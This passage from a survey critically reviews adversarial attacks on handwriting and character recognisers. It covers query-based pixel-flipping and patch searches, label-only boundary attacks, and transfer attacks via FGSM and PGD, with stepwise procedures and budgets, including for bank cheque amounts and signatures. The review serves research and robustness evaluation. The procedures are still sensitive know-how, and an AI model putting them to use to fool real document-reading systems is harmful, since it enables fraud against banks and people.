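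On an image of that size, a successful Square Attack with ε at 0.05 changes up to 1,024 pixels, with an L2 of at most 1.6. A successful Pixle attack with 27 full flips has an L2 of 5.2. Square Attack's change is larger by L0, but Pixle's is larger by L2 and L∞.

### Covering the image with rectangles

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) uses thin filled rectangles, which can look like scratches or pen marks. Each rectangle has a fixed length and width and a random position, angle and colour.

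The search has two phases. In the first, the attacker tries 25 random rectangles, adds the best one, and repeats until the rectangles cover enough of the image. The attacker adds the best of the 25 even if it makes the model more confident. In the second phase, the attacker removes one rectangle at a time, tries 25 replacements, and accepts one only if it beats the original. With 1% of the image covered, the second phase raised the success rate on one classifier from 64.0% to 84.6%. With 2% covered, it raised the rate from 95.6% to 99.4%.

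Gupta and colleagues also reran two earlier patch attacks, IMPACT and Patch-RS, on the same images and hardware. At the 2% coverage limit, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of 796 queries. IMPACT succeeded on 95.8% with 839 queries, and Patch-RS on 92.4% with 1,557. The difference in computing time was larger, at 0.22 seconds per image for STROKE and 22.53 for IMPACT. The comparison of success rates slightly favors STROKE, because its coverage limit applies to the average over a batch of images and a single image can exceed 2%.

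All these tests used photographs. In handwriting, a dark bar across an l would turn it into a t, so the experimenter would need people to check that the attack had not changed the letters.

### Following the border between two answers

Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score for attackers who see only the label. They started from an image that the model already gave the target label, added random noise to it many times and counted how often the model still gave that label. Each measurement therefore takes many queries, and the median number of queries per attack rose from 11,550 with scores to 2.7 million with labels alone. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price they quote for a commercial image service, that raises the cost from about $28 to about $6,500.

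Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), uses the model's label directly. The attacker starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a clear l when the original is a t, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Each proposed change combines a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original the same, with a small step towards the original. If the model still reads the new image as anything but a t, the attacker accepts it, and otherwise tries another. The image soon reaches the border between the two answers, then moves along it and gradually gets closer to the t. If too many proposals fail, the attacker shortens the steps.

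HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), estimates which direction to move in instead of wandering. The attacker first finds the border by repeatedly halving the line between the misread image and the original. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then adds small random patterns to the image at the border, weighting each pattern +1 if it produces a wrong answer and −1 if it produces the right one. The weighted average of the patterns points away from the border into the region of wrong answers. The attacker takes a step in that direction and searches again along the line to the original, which usually gives a border point closer to the original than the last one.

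The attacker has to make the estimate at the border because elsewhere nearly all the labels are the same and give no information about direction. On a flat border, 100 labels for a 32 × 32 letter give a direction with about 24% of the ideal effect, slightly better than the 22% from 50 pairs of scores. Labels are less useful in practice because real borders curve and the attacker needs extra queries to find the border again after every step.

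A score-based attack can stop when the label flips. These two methods have no such stopping point, because they start with a wrong label and use more queries only to make the change smaller. Their query counts therefore mean little without the size of the change at that point.

Binarisation interferes with the halving. If both the starting letter and the original are pure black and white, all the pixels in which they differ cross the threshold together, halfway along the line, so the search always ends at the midpoint and the attacker learns nothing about which pixels matter. Sun and colleagues argue that transcriptions have no border, but an attacker could define one, for instance by counting every transcription without a certain word as wrong.

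### Why Gaussian noise is a baseline

El Khayati and colleagues list Gaussian noise among their black-box attacks, alongside Square and Pixle. Gaussian noise adds a random value from a bell curve to each pixel without using the model's answers, so it doesn't search. In a footnote, Andriushchenko and colleagues make a related distinction between random search, which builds each proposal on the last successful one, and drawing random images within the budget.

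Random noise is a useful baseline because it shows how many letters the model misreads simply because the image is worse. If the model misreads 90% of letters with noise and 95% after a search within the same budget, the search has added little. A fair comparison also tries as many noisy copies of each letter as the search makes queries. If the model has a 0.5% chance of misreading a single noisy copy, it has a 99.3% chance of misreading at least one of 1,000 independent copies.

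### How the methods compare

| Method | Feedback needed | Kind of change | Queries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Any pixel, keeping L2 small | 256 per step, up to 768,000 per run on digits |
| NES | Scores | Every pixel, each by at most ε | Median 11,550 (targeted) |
| NES, labels only | Label | Every pixel, each by at most ε | Median 2.7 million (targeted) |
| Square Attack | Scores | Every pixel, each by at most ε | Average 31 to 197 |
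| Pixle, 3 × 3 patches | Scores | Some pixels, each by any amount | Average 80 to 519 |
| STROKE | Scores | Rectangles over about 1% to 2% of the image | Average 176 to 1,469 |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Label | The whole image, by less and less | No fixed number; more queries give a smaller change |
| Gaussian noise | None | Every pixel, at random | None needed to build it |

These figures give only a rough ranking. Targeted attacks are harder, which inflates the NES figures relative to the untargeted ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues average over successful attacks only, while Gupta and colleagues count each failure as the full limit of 10,000 queries. BlackboxBench (2025) compares many black-box attacks within one framework, which removes some of these differences, but like STROKE, it uses general image classifiers and no handwriting. Images of letters have far fewer pixels than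 most photographs, which should reduce the number of queries a search needs, but blank paper and binarisation cancel many of the changes these methods try.

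## Experiments that query classifiers of Arabic letters

In May 2026, El Khayati and colleagues published the results of five black-box attacks on networks that read handwritten Arabic letters, with success rates of up to 100%. They believe that nobody had systematically examined the security of Arabic handwriting recognition before. Several of their reported numbers are probably misleading.

### The networks, the letters and the attacks

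The four targets were the compact networks MobileNet, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet. El Khayati and colleagues trained one version of each from random weights and two from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one of the ImageNet versions they retrained the whole network, and in the other they froze the layers that extract features and retrained only the final ones. They say they chose which networks to attack by their accuracy on the test letters.

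The letters came from two collections. El-Sawy, Loey and EL-Bakry (2017) created the first, the *Arabic Handwritten Characters Dataset* (AHCD), by having 60 people write every letter ten times, which gave 16,800 images. No writer appears in both the training set and the test set. The second collection, IFHCDB, contains Farsi (Persian) handwriting. Farsi uses all 28 Arabic letters and a few more, and the experiment kept only the Arabic ones. That left 12,440 test images, compared with 3,360 in AHCD.

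Three of the attacks worked directly on the targets. These were Gaussian noise, which involves no search, and two search-based attacks, Square Attack and Pixle. The other two were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step several times and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the budget. Both FGSM and PGD need gradients, so El Khayati and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on a fifth network, EfficientNet, and submitted them to the four targets.

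They describe these conditions as realistic because the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights. But Pixle and Square Attack also rely on confidence scores, which some services don't return. An attacker might get scores from a network that runs on their own phone, but then they could perhaps also copy the network and use a white-box attack.

### Results

Each cell shows the accuracy under attack as a percentage, with the reported success rate in brackets. The study gives no success rates for PGD or FGSM.

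AHCD:

| Network | No attack | Gaussian noise | Square | Pixle | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 94.91 | 3.54 (96.27) | 3.54 (96.27) | 0.21 (99.78) | 50.01 | 50.19 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.00 | 7.65 (92.07) | 5.69 (94.01) | 84.13 (11.44) | 65.73 | 65.73 |
| ShuffleNet | 95.15 | 3.57 (96.28) | 3.54 (96.28) | 0.51 (99.47) | 17.80 | 17.80 |
| MnasNet | 86.13 | 9.05 (89.73) | 2.80 (96.75) | 0.06 (99.93) | 19.83 | 19.62 |

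IFHCDB:

| Network | No attack | Gaussian noise | Square | Pixle | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 98.08 | 28.17 (71.49) | 23.85 (75.67) | 0.02 (99.98) | 85.21 | 85.10 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.01 | 46.27 (52.24) | 41.81 (56.00) | 0.00 (100) | 58.83 | 58.09 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.82 | 28.99 (70.60) | 24.88 (74.57) | 0.00 (100) | 10.92 | 10.93 |
| MnasNet | 91.97 | 24.70 (73.47) | 9.60 (89.56) | 5.42 (94.11) | 3.98 | 3.95 |

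Pixle succeeded on 94% to 100% of letters in seven of the eight tests, but on only 11.44% in the eighth, against SqueezeNet on AHCD. No network resisted every attack. MobileNet, for example, still classified 85% of the IFHCDB letters correctly under the transferred attacks but almost none under Pixle.

The written discussion doesn't match all of these figures. It describes ShuffleNet's accuracy under Square Attack as near zero on both collections, but on IFHCDB it was 24.88%. It also says that the transferred attacks had a limited effect on IFHCDB, which is true of MobileNet but not of ShuffleNet or MnasNet.

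The success rates for Pixle and Square Attack equal the relative fall in accuracy to within 0.01 points. Most of the rates for Gaussian noise are slightly higher than the relative fall, probably because noise sometimes turns a wrong classification into a right one. For SqueezeNet on IFHCDB, the relative fall is 51.30%, but the reported success rate is 52.24%. That success rate means that SqueezeNet classified 45.38% of all the images correctly both with and without noise. Its total accuracy under noise was 46.27%, so it apparently classified about 110 letters correctly only when they were noisy.

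The accuracies without an attack are lower than the same group has achieved elsewhere. El Khayati, Elouahbi and Semma (2026), in *Embedded ConvNet Ensembles*, trained the same four architectures on the same two collections. Their best MnasNet classified 98.6% of the IFHCDB letters correctly, against 91.97% for the one in the attack study, whose error rate was therefore almost six times as high. On AHCD, all four attacked networks were 1 to 4 percentage points less accurate than their best counterparts. The attack study doesn't explain the gap. It may have used different versions of the networks, or its software may have prepared the images differently.

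### One answer for every letter

Four of the AHCD results are almost identical. MobileNet scored 3.54% under both Gaussian noise and Square Attack, and ShuffleNet scored 3.57% and 3.54%.

AHCD has 28 classes, as galilai-group's *Arabic Characters* confirms, with 120 test images of each. A network that assigns every image to the same class is right on 120 of 3,360 images, or 3.57%. If it misses one of those 120, its accuracy is 3.54%. The two networks had probably begun assigning almost every image to a single class.

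Random guessing would also average 3.57%, but with a standard deviation of about 11 images. A guessing network would get between 119 and 121 images right only about 11% of the time, and four independent results would all fall in that range about once in 6,600 tries. The study doesn't report how often each network gave each answer, which would show whether the networks were guessing.

The count of 119 is less certain because some of the published accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of images out of 3,360. For example, 50.01% falls between 1,680 images (50.00%) and 1,681 (50.03%). The study may have averaged its accuracies over batches of unequal size, which could also turn 3.57% into 3.54%.

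If the networks did collapse to one answer, a success rate of 96% is weak evidence about the attack, because blank images would produce nearly the same rate. Given only blank images, MobileNet would give the same answer 3,360 times and be right 120 times, an accuracy of 3.57%. The success rate would be (94.91 − 3.57) / 94.91 = 96.24%, and the study reports 96.27% for both noise and Square Attack. Failing to read a ruined image is not a special weakness, so these results would be evidence of one only if people could still read the letters.

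The same check doesn't work for IFHCDB, where some letters are much more common than others. A network that always predicted a common letter would score well above 3.57%, and the study doesn't give the number of test images for each letter.

Square Attack also did little better than random noise. On AHCD, its success rate was 2 points higher for SqueezeNet, 7 points higher for MnasNet, and the same for the other two networks. On IFHCDB, it was about 4 points higher for three networks and 16 points higher for MnasNet. This comparison is approximate because the two attacks may have changed the images by different amounts.

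Pixle's results can't come from a collapse of this kind. A network that gives the same answer for every letter gets 3.57% of AHCD right, whereas MnasNet under Pixle got 0.06%, or 2 letters out of 3,360. Pixle must have pushed different letters towards different wrong answers. Of the three direct attacks, it is the only one with clear evidence that the search itself caused the errors.

### How large were the changes?

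The study reports no limit on the change per pixel for Square Attack, FGSM or PGD, no standard deviation for the noise, no patch size or number of rounds for Pixle, and no query counts. Pomponi and colleagues reported the numbers of queries and altered pixels when they tested Pixle on photographs, but those figures don't apply to letters on blank paper.

El Khayati and colleagues nevertheless call the changes "almost imperceptible to the human eye" and say that the letters keep their structure. They support neither claim with a test on human readers or a measure of the distance between the original and altered images. A test with readers would be particularly useful because changing a few pixels can turn one Arabic letter into another.

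Earlier work by the group suggests that the noise was strong. In *Leveraging Transfer Learning and Mobile-enabled Convolutional Neural Networks*, El Khayati, Maafiri and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and measured how much each network's outputs varied across noisy copies. For MobileNet, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet with all layers trained on AHCD, the variance was at most 0.0191. The outputs seem to be raw scores, not probabilities, because one network's variance on IFHCDB was above 300, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. On that scale, a variance of 0.0191 is small and would rarely change an answer.

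In the attack study, noise reduced the accuracy of the same three architectures on AHCD to between 3.5% and 7.7%, so it was probably stronger than 0.1. That inference isn't safe, because the variance would also be small if noise pushed every copy of a letter towards the same wrong answer, as would happen if a classifier gave one answer for every input.

### The examples built on EfficientNet

The effect of the transferred examples varied widely between models. On IFHCDB, PGD reduced accuracy by a relative 13% for MobileNet (to 85.21%), 38% for SqueezeNet, 89% for ShuffleNet and 96% for MnasNet (to 3.98%). On AHCD, the relative falls were 31% for SqueezeNet, 47% for MobileNet, 77% for MnasNet and 81% for ShuffleNet. The transferred examples reduced MnasNet's accuracy on IFHCDB slightly more than Pixle did, and they used no queries.

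It's hard to tell how much of this damage is due to the gradients. The study doesn't report how EfficientNet itself performed on the examples, so it's unclear whether the attack worked even on the network it was built for. It also doesn't compare the examples with random changes of the same size, which a fragile network such as MnasNet might have failed on too.

PGD and FGSM also gave nearly identical results. The accuracies under the two attacks differ by at most 0.74 points across all eight pairs, and on AHCD they agree to two decimal places for SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet. PGD is normally the stronger attack on the network that supplies the gradients, because it recalculates them after every step. That advantage may not carry over to other networks, but such a close match on all four targets and both datasets would be a coincidence.

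The study does not test any of the possible explanations. PGD may have used a single step, or steps as large as the whole budget, which would make it nearly the same as FGSM. EfficientNet may also be almost linear around each letter, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested deep networks are. The signs of the gradient would then stay the same from step to step, so PGD's small steps would add up to FGSM's single large step. In either case, the experiment effectively tested only one transfer attack.

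A more troubling possibility is that something other than the gradients damaged the images in the same way in both attacks. Kim (2020) warns users of *Torchattacks*, a widely available library of attacks, that the attacks must receive images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Many networks instead expect normalised images, in which the software has subtracted an average brightness and rescaled the result, making many values negative. Kim therefore tells users to put the normalisation inside the network. If someone normalises the images first and the attack then trims every value to the range from 0 to 1, all the negative values become 0, which damages the letter before the attack has added anything.

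The study doesn't name its software, so there is no evidence that this happened. Running the attacks with a budget of zero would be an easy check, since the accuracy should then be the same as without an attack. Gaussian noise and Square Attack are worth checking too, because the same mistake could make a network assign every letter to the same class.

### Why did SqueezeNet withstand Pixle?

Pixle left SqueezeNet with 84.13% accuracy on AHCD and 0% on IFHCDB. El Khayati and colleagues suggest that the network may generalise better on "shallower or non-noisy datasets". SqueezeNet also resisted the transferred examples, but its accuracy on AHCD fell to 7.65% under noise and 5.69% under Square Attack, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers leave the reasons to future research, along with defences such as adversarial training.

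The training may have differed between the two collections, since SqueezeNet's design was the same on both and can't fully explain the difference. In their work on ensembles, El Khayati and colleagues report that SqueezeNet classified about 98% of IFHCDB correctly when they trained all its layers and 95.2% with frozen features. The attacked network's accuracy on IFHCDB was 95.01%, close to that of the frozen version. On AHCD, the frozen version reached only 82.0%, so the attacked network there, at 95.00%, almost certainly had all its layers trained. The two tests may therefore have compared a network that used features learned from photographs with one that had learned features from letters.

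This explanation has two problems. The group says it selected networks by their test performance, which should have ruled out the frozen version on IFHCDB. The attacked SqueezeNet also had the highest accuracy of the four under noise on IFHCDB, which would not be expected of the frozen version. In the 2025 work by El Khayati and colleagues, the frozen SqueezeNet's outputs varied at least 17 times as much under noise as those of the fully trained ones on the same letters.

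Overconfidence is another possible explanation, but it seems unlikely to account for the difference alone. If a network's confidence in the right letter is so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to 1, small changes to the image may have no measurable effect, which leaves Pixle's search with no signal to guide it. In the 2025 work, SqueezeNet's predictions on AHCD had an average entropy of only 0.03. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one letter gets all the probability. But ShuffleNet's average entropy was nearly as low, at 0.04, and Pixle still reduced its accuracy to 0.51%.

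The exception may also come from a fault in a single run, such as a search that stopped after too few rounds. The study reports only one figure for each test, with no repeats. Running Pixle again with different random choices, and recording the network's confidence after each round, would show whether the search was failing to find improvements or ended too early. Until someone does this, the 11.44% figure is weak evidence that SqueezeNet resists attacks that rearrange pixels.

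### From letters to words, and to other scripts

Software sometimes reads letters one at a time. El Khayati and colleagues mention forms with separate characters, quiz answers and postal codes. A misread letter on such a form can go straight into the record, so results on isolated letters apply there fairly directly.

The 2025 work also includes a simple reader for joined-up words. It cuts handwritten words into letters, classifies each letter with MobileNet or ShuffleNet, and uses letter-pair frequencies to correct unlikely sequences. The attack study covers only isolated letters, so it's unknown how many of the errors this correction would repair. It might work well against an attack that changes how one letter in a word is classified, but it would have little information to use if the network gave the same answer for every letter.

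No comparable query attack on Indic, Chinese or Japanese letters appears to have been published. The closest for Persian is the IFHCDB experiment, which used letters from a Farsi collection but left out those that Arabic lacks. Tamura and colleagues attacked recognisers of Chinese online handwriting by transfer, without queries. *High Cursive Complex Character Recognition using GAN External Classifier* (2025) uses adversarial noise for training rather than attack. It generates artificial images of characters, adds the noise to them and trains a classifier on the result to read complex Bangla characters more accurately. Higher accuracy on ordinary Bangla characters doesn't show how the classifier would respond to an attacker.

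## Experiments on black-and-white characters and digit strings

Square Attack and the fast gradient sign method shift pixels by shades of grey, and most of those shifts disappear when software converts the image to pure black and white. An attacker then has to flip a few chosen pixels from black to white or white to black. In 2020, Balkanski and colleagues published SCAR (Shaded Combinatorial Attack on Recognition systems), an attack designed for such images. They said nobody had studied attacks on classifiers of black-and-white images before. They tested SCAR on handwritten digits and letters, and on strings of digits from bank cheques.

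### Why grey changes vanish

Balkanski and colleagues binarised MNIST digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 255, by setting values of 128 or more to 1 and lower values to 0. An attack that shifts each pixel by up to 25, about a tenth of the range, can then flip only pixels with values from 103 to 152. *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) gives the same explanation for why binarisation at 128 made a network harder to attack.

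An attacker who submits a grey image could still flip such a pixel with a barely noticeable change. But Balkanski and colleagues attacked images they had already binarised, so each flip turned a black pixel white or a white pixel black.

An attacker could adapt older attacks to black-and-white images in two ways. The first is to treat the image as grey, run the attack and round the result to black and white, but the rounding undoes the small changes. The second is to make the steps large enough to flip pixels, but an attack that changes every pixel then flips a great many of them. The remaining problem is to choose which few of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels to flip. There are about 35 quadrillion ways to choose seven, too many to try them all.

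### Greedy flipping

The simplest version of the attack, Vanilla-SCAR, chooses one pixel at a time. The attacker submits 784 copies of a digit, each with a different pixel flipped, and keeps the flip that most lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. The attacker then repeats this with the altered image until the model gives another answer or the number of flips reaches a set limit. Each round takes 784 queries, so seven flips take 5,488.

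A greedy search can overlook flips that work only in combination. If flipping two pixels together would break a stroke but flipping either alone does little, the attacker will pick others. The number of flips a greedy attack needs is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number that would work. Testing every pair of pixels would take 306,936 queries per digit.

Vanilla-SCAR also leaves visible marks, since the most damaging pixel may lie on blank paper or in the middle of a stroke.

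### How SCAR hides its flips and saves queries

SCAR normally chooses among pixels on the edges of strokes. A pixel is on an edge if at least one of its eight neighbours is the opposite colour. Changes there look like marks made by an unsteady pen. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (2020), which tested several kinds of pixel noise on MNIST, compares altered edge pixels to "bad handwriting", with strokes that are too thin, too thick or uneven.

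The restriction also shortens the search. A 1 drawn as a bar 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall has 60 ink pixels, of which 42 touch white pixels, and 50 white pixels touch the bar. A full round therefore takes 92 queries instead of 784. In the published procedure, the attacker recomputes the edges after each flip, so a series of flips could grow outwards from a stroke.

To save more queries, SCAR reuses earlier measurements. Balkanski and colleagues call the fall in confidence from flipping a pixel its gain. The attack relies on two patterns from their test on the printed word "idle": large gains cluster together and tend to persist from round to round. With their threshold of 0.1, each round runs as follows:

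1. Measure the pixels whose last known gain was at least 0.1, and the eight neighbours of the pixel flipped last.
2. If any of them now has a gain of at least 0.1, flip the best one and start the next round.
3. Otherwise, measure every edge pixel and flip the best one, however small its gain.

Suppose the first round on the bar finds five pixels with a gain of at least 0.1. The second round starts with at most 5 + 8 = 13 queries, and if one of those pixels still reaches the threshold, the attacker skips the rest. The first two flips then take at most 105 queries, compared with 1,568 for the plain greedy search.

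The saving depends on the model's confidence. If the model assigns 99.9% confidence to the right digit and no single pixel flip lowers that by 10 percentage points, the attacker must test every edge pixel in each round until the confidence begins to fall.

### How many flips the attack may use

Balkanski and colleagues tied the budget to the amount of ink:

```
flips allowed  =  1/5  ×  ink pixels in the image  /  characters in the text
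```

The attack can flip up to 20 pixels in a single digit with 100 ink pixels, and also up to 20 in total in a string of four digits with 400 ink pixels. This rule makes images of different sizes easier to compare than a fixed number of pixels would, because blank margins don't increase the number of flips allowed.

Twenty flips is still a generous limit for a single character. That many flips would change only 2.6% of a 784-pixel image but could erase a fifth of the ink. Balkanski and colleagues show examples of altered images but report no test with human readers.

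Other evidence suggests that people do notice such changes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports an experiment in which 200 people saw 100 MNIST digits altered by an earlier attack and had to guess the machine's wrong answer. 89% of them did so more often than chance, and agreement with the machine was above chance for 73% of the images. The altered pixels were thus visible and hinted at the wrong digit, though this doesn't mean that people misread the digits, since those in earlier research had kept to the original reading. Because people can notice the changes, a recogniser's misreading after seven flips is better evidence of a weakness than one after 20.

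### Results on digits and letters

The letters came from EMNIST, a larger collection in the same format as MNIST. Balkanski and colleagues used only its lowercase letters, because mistaking a capital for the same letter in lowercase would not change the meaning of a word. They trained five types of model on each collection, from logistic regression, which weighs each pixel separately, to convolutional networks. Their accuracy without an attack was as follows:

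| Model | MNIST digits | EMNIST lowercase letters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.87% | 80.87% |
| Support vector machine | 94.11% | 87.53% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 98.01% | 93.46% |
| Convolutional network | 99.02% | 95.04% |
| LeNet5, a convolutional network from 1998 | 99.01% | 94.33% |

For the attacks, they picked ten correctly read images at random from each class, which makes 100 digits and 260 letters.

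The plain greedy version fooled the convolutional network on 80% of the digits with at most seven flips, or less than 1% of the pixels. With only 100 digits, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 71% to 87%. Classifiers can in theory be far more robust than this network, since Balkanski and colleagues proved that some withstand more than 100 flips on at least one image per class.

SCAR used far fewer queries than the plain version and altered slightly more pixels, while its success rate at each number of flips was very close to the plain version's. The experiments compared both with two older attacks that also limit the number of changed pixels.

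SimBA is a 2019 attack on colour images. Its black-and-white version picks a pixel at random and flips it if that lowers the classifier's confidence at all. This takes few queries but wastes flips on small reductions. If an attacker could make at most twenty flips and each lowered the confidence by one point, the confidence would fall only from 98% to 78%. For this reason, SimBA's success rate stopped rising even with more queries.

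Pointwise, an attack by Schott and colleagues, adds random black and white specks to an image until the model misreads it, then restores the altered pixels one by one as long as the model still misreads it.

| Attack | Feedback it uses | Success on MNIST (convolutional network) | Success on EMNIST (LeNet5) | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-SCAR | Scores | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Fewest |
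| SCAR | Scores | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Slightly more than Vanilla-SCAR |
| Pointwise | Label | About 85% | About 98% | Between SCAR and SimBA |
| SimBA | Scores | About 40% | About 65% | Most |

The success rates are for the full budget of a fifth of the ink. Pointwise seems more useful than its lower rank suggests, because it needs only the model's answer and would work unchanged against a recogniser that doesn't reveal its confidence values. SCAR needs those values and would be useless in that case. On the letters, Pointwise's success rate was only about two percentage points lower than SCAR's, although it altered more pixels.

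Both older attacks did better on the letters than on the digits. Letters have 26 classes, so there are more possible wrong answers, and LeNet5 was less accurate on them even without an attack. But the network was also different, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Balkanski and colleagues describe these two cases as representative of their neural networks. The appendix plots the other eight combinations of model and collection as curves, without a table of success rates. They report that SCAR and its plain version were the only attacks with success rates consistently close to 100% across the models. The more accurate models were therefore also vulnerable, though success rates give little indication of whether attacking them took more flips.

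The results also suggest that an earlier measurement overstated robustness. In 2018, Schott and colleagues found that their binarising network still read 38% of MNIST digits correctly when attacks could change up to 12 pixels. The plain greedy attack left only 20% of the digits correctly read after seven flips. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks differed and Schott and colleagues' figure includes digits misread from the start. But the gap suggests that the 2018 attacks missed many small sets of flips that a greedy search would have found.

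### Digit strings from Uruguayan cheques

Balkanski and colleagues also attacked a recogniser that reads whole handwritten amounts. They used ORAND-CAR-A, a collection of 5,793 images of amounts from a Uruguayan bank's real cheques. Each image has two to eight digits and some background noise. They converted the colour images to black and white, trained the recogniser on 2,009 of them and attacked a random selection of the remaining 3,784.

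Their recogniser had a convolutional layer followed by three recurrent layers that read the image in both directions. It used CTC, so it didn't have to separate the digits first. It scored 85.7% on the test images, enough to have won a 2014 competition on the same collection. If that figure counts fully correct amounts and errors on separate digits are independent, it corresponds to about 97% per digit for a five-digit amount. They attacked only amounts that the network had read correctly.

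Each cheque image has about 50,000 pixels, so the plain greedy version needs about 50,000 queries per flip, or 350,000 for seven flips. That is feasible with a network on the experimenter's own computer but hardly with a paid service. SCAR's restriction to edges matters more here than on MNIST, because most of a cheque image is paper far from any stroke.

Balkanski and colleagues reported results similar to those on the MNIST network. SCAR and its plain version needed the fewest altered pixels. Pointwise had a high success rate with few queries but altered more pixels, and SimBA succeeded on less than 20% of the strings.

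The SCAR paper attributes SimBA's failure to pixel flips scattered over several digits. The budget for a whole string equals a fifth of the ink in an average digit. If the budget is 20 flips spread evenly over five digits, each digit gets four, which may not be enough to change any of them. SCAR can put all 20 into whichever digit is easiest to change, and one wrong digit makes the whole amount wrong. A longer amount gives the attacker more digits to choose from but no more flips.

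This experiment is better evidence about practical recognition than the tests on single characters, because the network had to read joined or unevenly spaced digits without help. Numbers are also a worst case for the defender because almost any sequence of digits is a possible amount, so a dictionary can't correct an error as it might in a word. But only the images came from the bank. Balkanski and colleagues trained the network themselves, and the attack had access to its confidence in the correct string.

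### Adding and erasing ink in pairs

*A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems* (Bayram and Barner, 2022) proposed ECoBA (Efficient Combinatorial Black-box Adversarial Attack), a successor to SCAR. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The attacker flips each background pixel in turn, records how much that worsens the classifier's performance, and ranks the pixels by their effect. The attacker then ranks the ink pixels in the same way and works down both lists together, filling in one background pixel and erasing one ink pixel at each step.

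One pass over an MNIST digit takes 784 queries. If the attacker never repeats the pass and checks the answer after each pair, four pairs would bring the total to 788 queries, compared with 5,488 for seven flips with the plain greedy search. The saving depends on a pixel having much the same effect after other flips as it had on the original image. Balkanski and colleagues' measurements on a printed word give this assumption some support, and it would hold exactly for a linear score. It could fail for neighbouring pixels that do the same damage, since flipping the second may then add nothing.

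Pairing each background flip with an ink flip keeps the amount of ink constant, but it can waste part of the budget. Suppose the two best background flips would lower the confidence by 0.12 and 0.11, and the best ink flip by 0.02. If the effects add up, the two background flips lower it by 0.23, while ECoBA's pair lowers it by 0.14.

The pairs also complicate comparisons with SCAR. In ECoBA, k is the number of pairs, so k = 10 means 20 altered pixels, whereas in SCAR k is the number of single flips. Each pair leaves the number of white pixels in the image unchanged but adds two to the L0 distance from the original, which is the usual perturbation budget. Guo and colleagues' statement that a pair leaves the L0 norm unchanged is therefore true only of the white-pixel count.

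Guo and colleagues criticise SCAR for needing larger changes to mislead a classifier, which agrees with Balkanski and colleagues' own finding that the restriction to edges requires extra flips. Guo and colleagues also describe SCAR as adding marks to the background near the characters, but it can erase ink at the edge of a stroke too. ECoBA's new elements are its single-pass ranking and its pairing. It drops SCAR's restriction to edges, so its changes may be easier to see.

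Bayram and Barner tested ECoBA, which they call simple and efficient, on two datasets and three classification networks. The datasets were probably MNIST and EMNIST, the only image collections in the reference list of the 2023 published version of *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*. A fair comparison with SCAR would require running both attacks on the same images and counting each ECoBA pair as two flips.

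Sparse-RS, an attack by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), uses random search to choose which pixels to change within a fixed limit. They report that it outperformed every other black-box attack, and even the white-box attacks, on models for MNIST and two collections of photographs. Nobody appears to have published the same test on binarised writing, but if the result holds there, the flip counts from SCAR and ECoBA overstate how robust the recognisers are.

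No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat or revise the SCAR or ECoBA experiments. Sun and colleagues' attack from August 2026 is the closest recent work, but it makes limited changes to grey levels and uses only the returned text. The figures for black-and-white characters therefore still come from small networks from 2020 and 2022, and nobody seems to have tested how many pixel flips a current transformer would withstand on the same images.

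### Signatures

A signature verifier compares a signature with genuine samples to judge who wrote it, then accepts or rejects it. An attacker may want a forgery accepted or a genuine signature rejected. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked such systems through queries and confined the changes to a region of the image. This restriction probably serves a similar purpose to SCAR's edge rule, since stray marks on the blank paper around a signature are easy to spot. Earlier, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, had found it easy to get genuine signatures rejected on four datasets, even without access to the trained classifier or the signatures used to train it. According to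 *DR-SigAttack*, a preprint that proposes another attack, defences can stop the traditional attacks on signatures. These results don't show how often a recogniser would misread a word, because a verifier doesn't read text.

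## Experiments in which the attacker never queries the target

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for adversarial examples on their own surrogate model, where they can compute exact gradients and try any number of changes unobserved. According to *BlackboxBench*, the attack can succeed even if the surrogate and target have very different architectures, as long as they perform the same task. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) reports that early evidence came from MNIST.

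### Three ways to build the example

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step on the surrogate, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

```
FGSM    x_adv  =  x + ε · sign( ∇L(x, y) )
PGD     x_next =  clip( x_now + α · sign( ∇L(x_now, y) ) )
```

Here x is the image, y is its true label, ε is the budget, and L is the surrogate's loss, which grows as the surrogate gives y a lower probability. PGD recomputes the gradient ∇L after each small step α, and "clip" returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. With ε at 0.1 and α at 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.60 could go to 0.63, 0.66 and 0.69 and then stop at 0.70. If the gradient at that pixel changed sign on the way, the pixel would move back, which can't happen in FGSM's single step. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. The basic iterative method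 (BIM) is the same procedure without the random start.

The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change δ that makes the surrogate misread the image:

```
minimise    ‖δ‖²  +  c · max( lead(x + δ), −κ )
```

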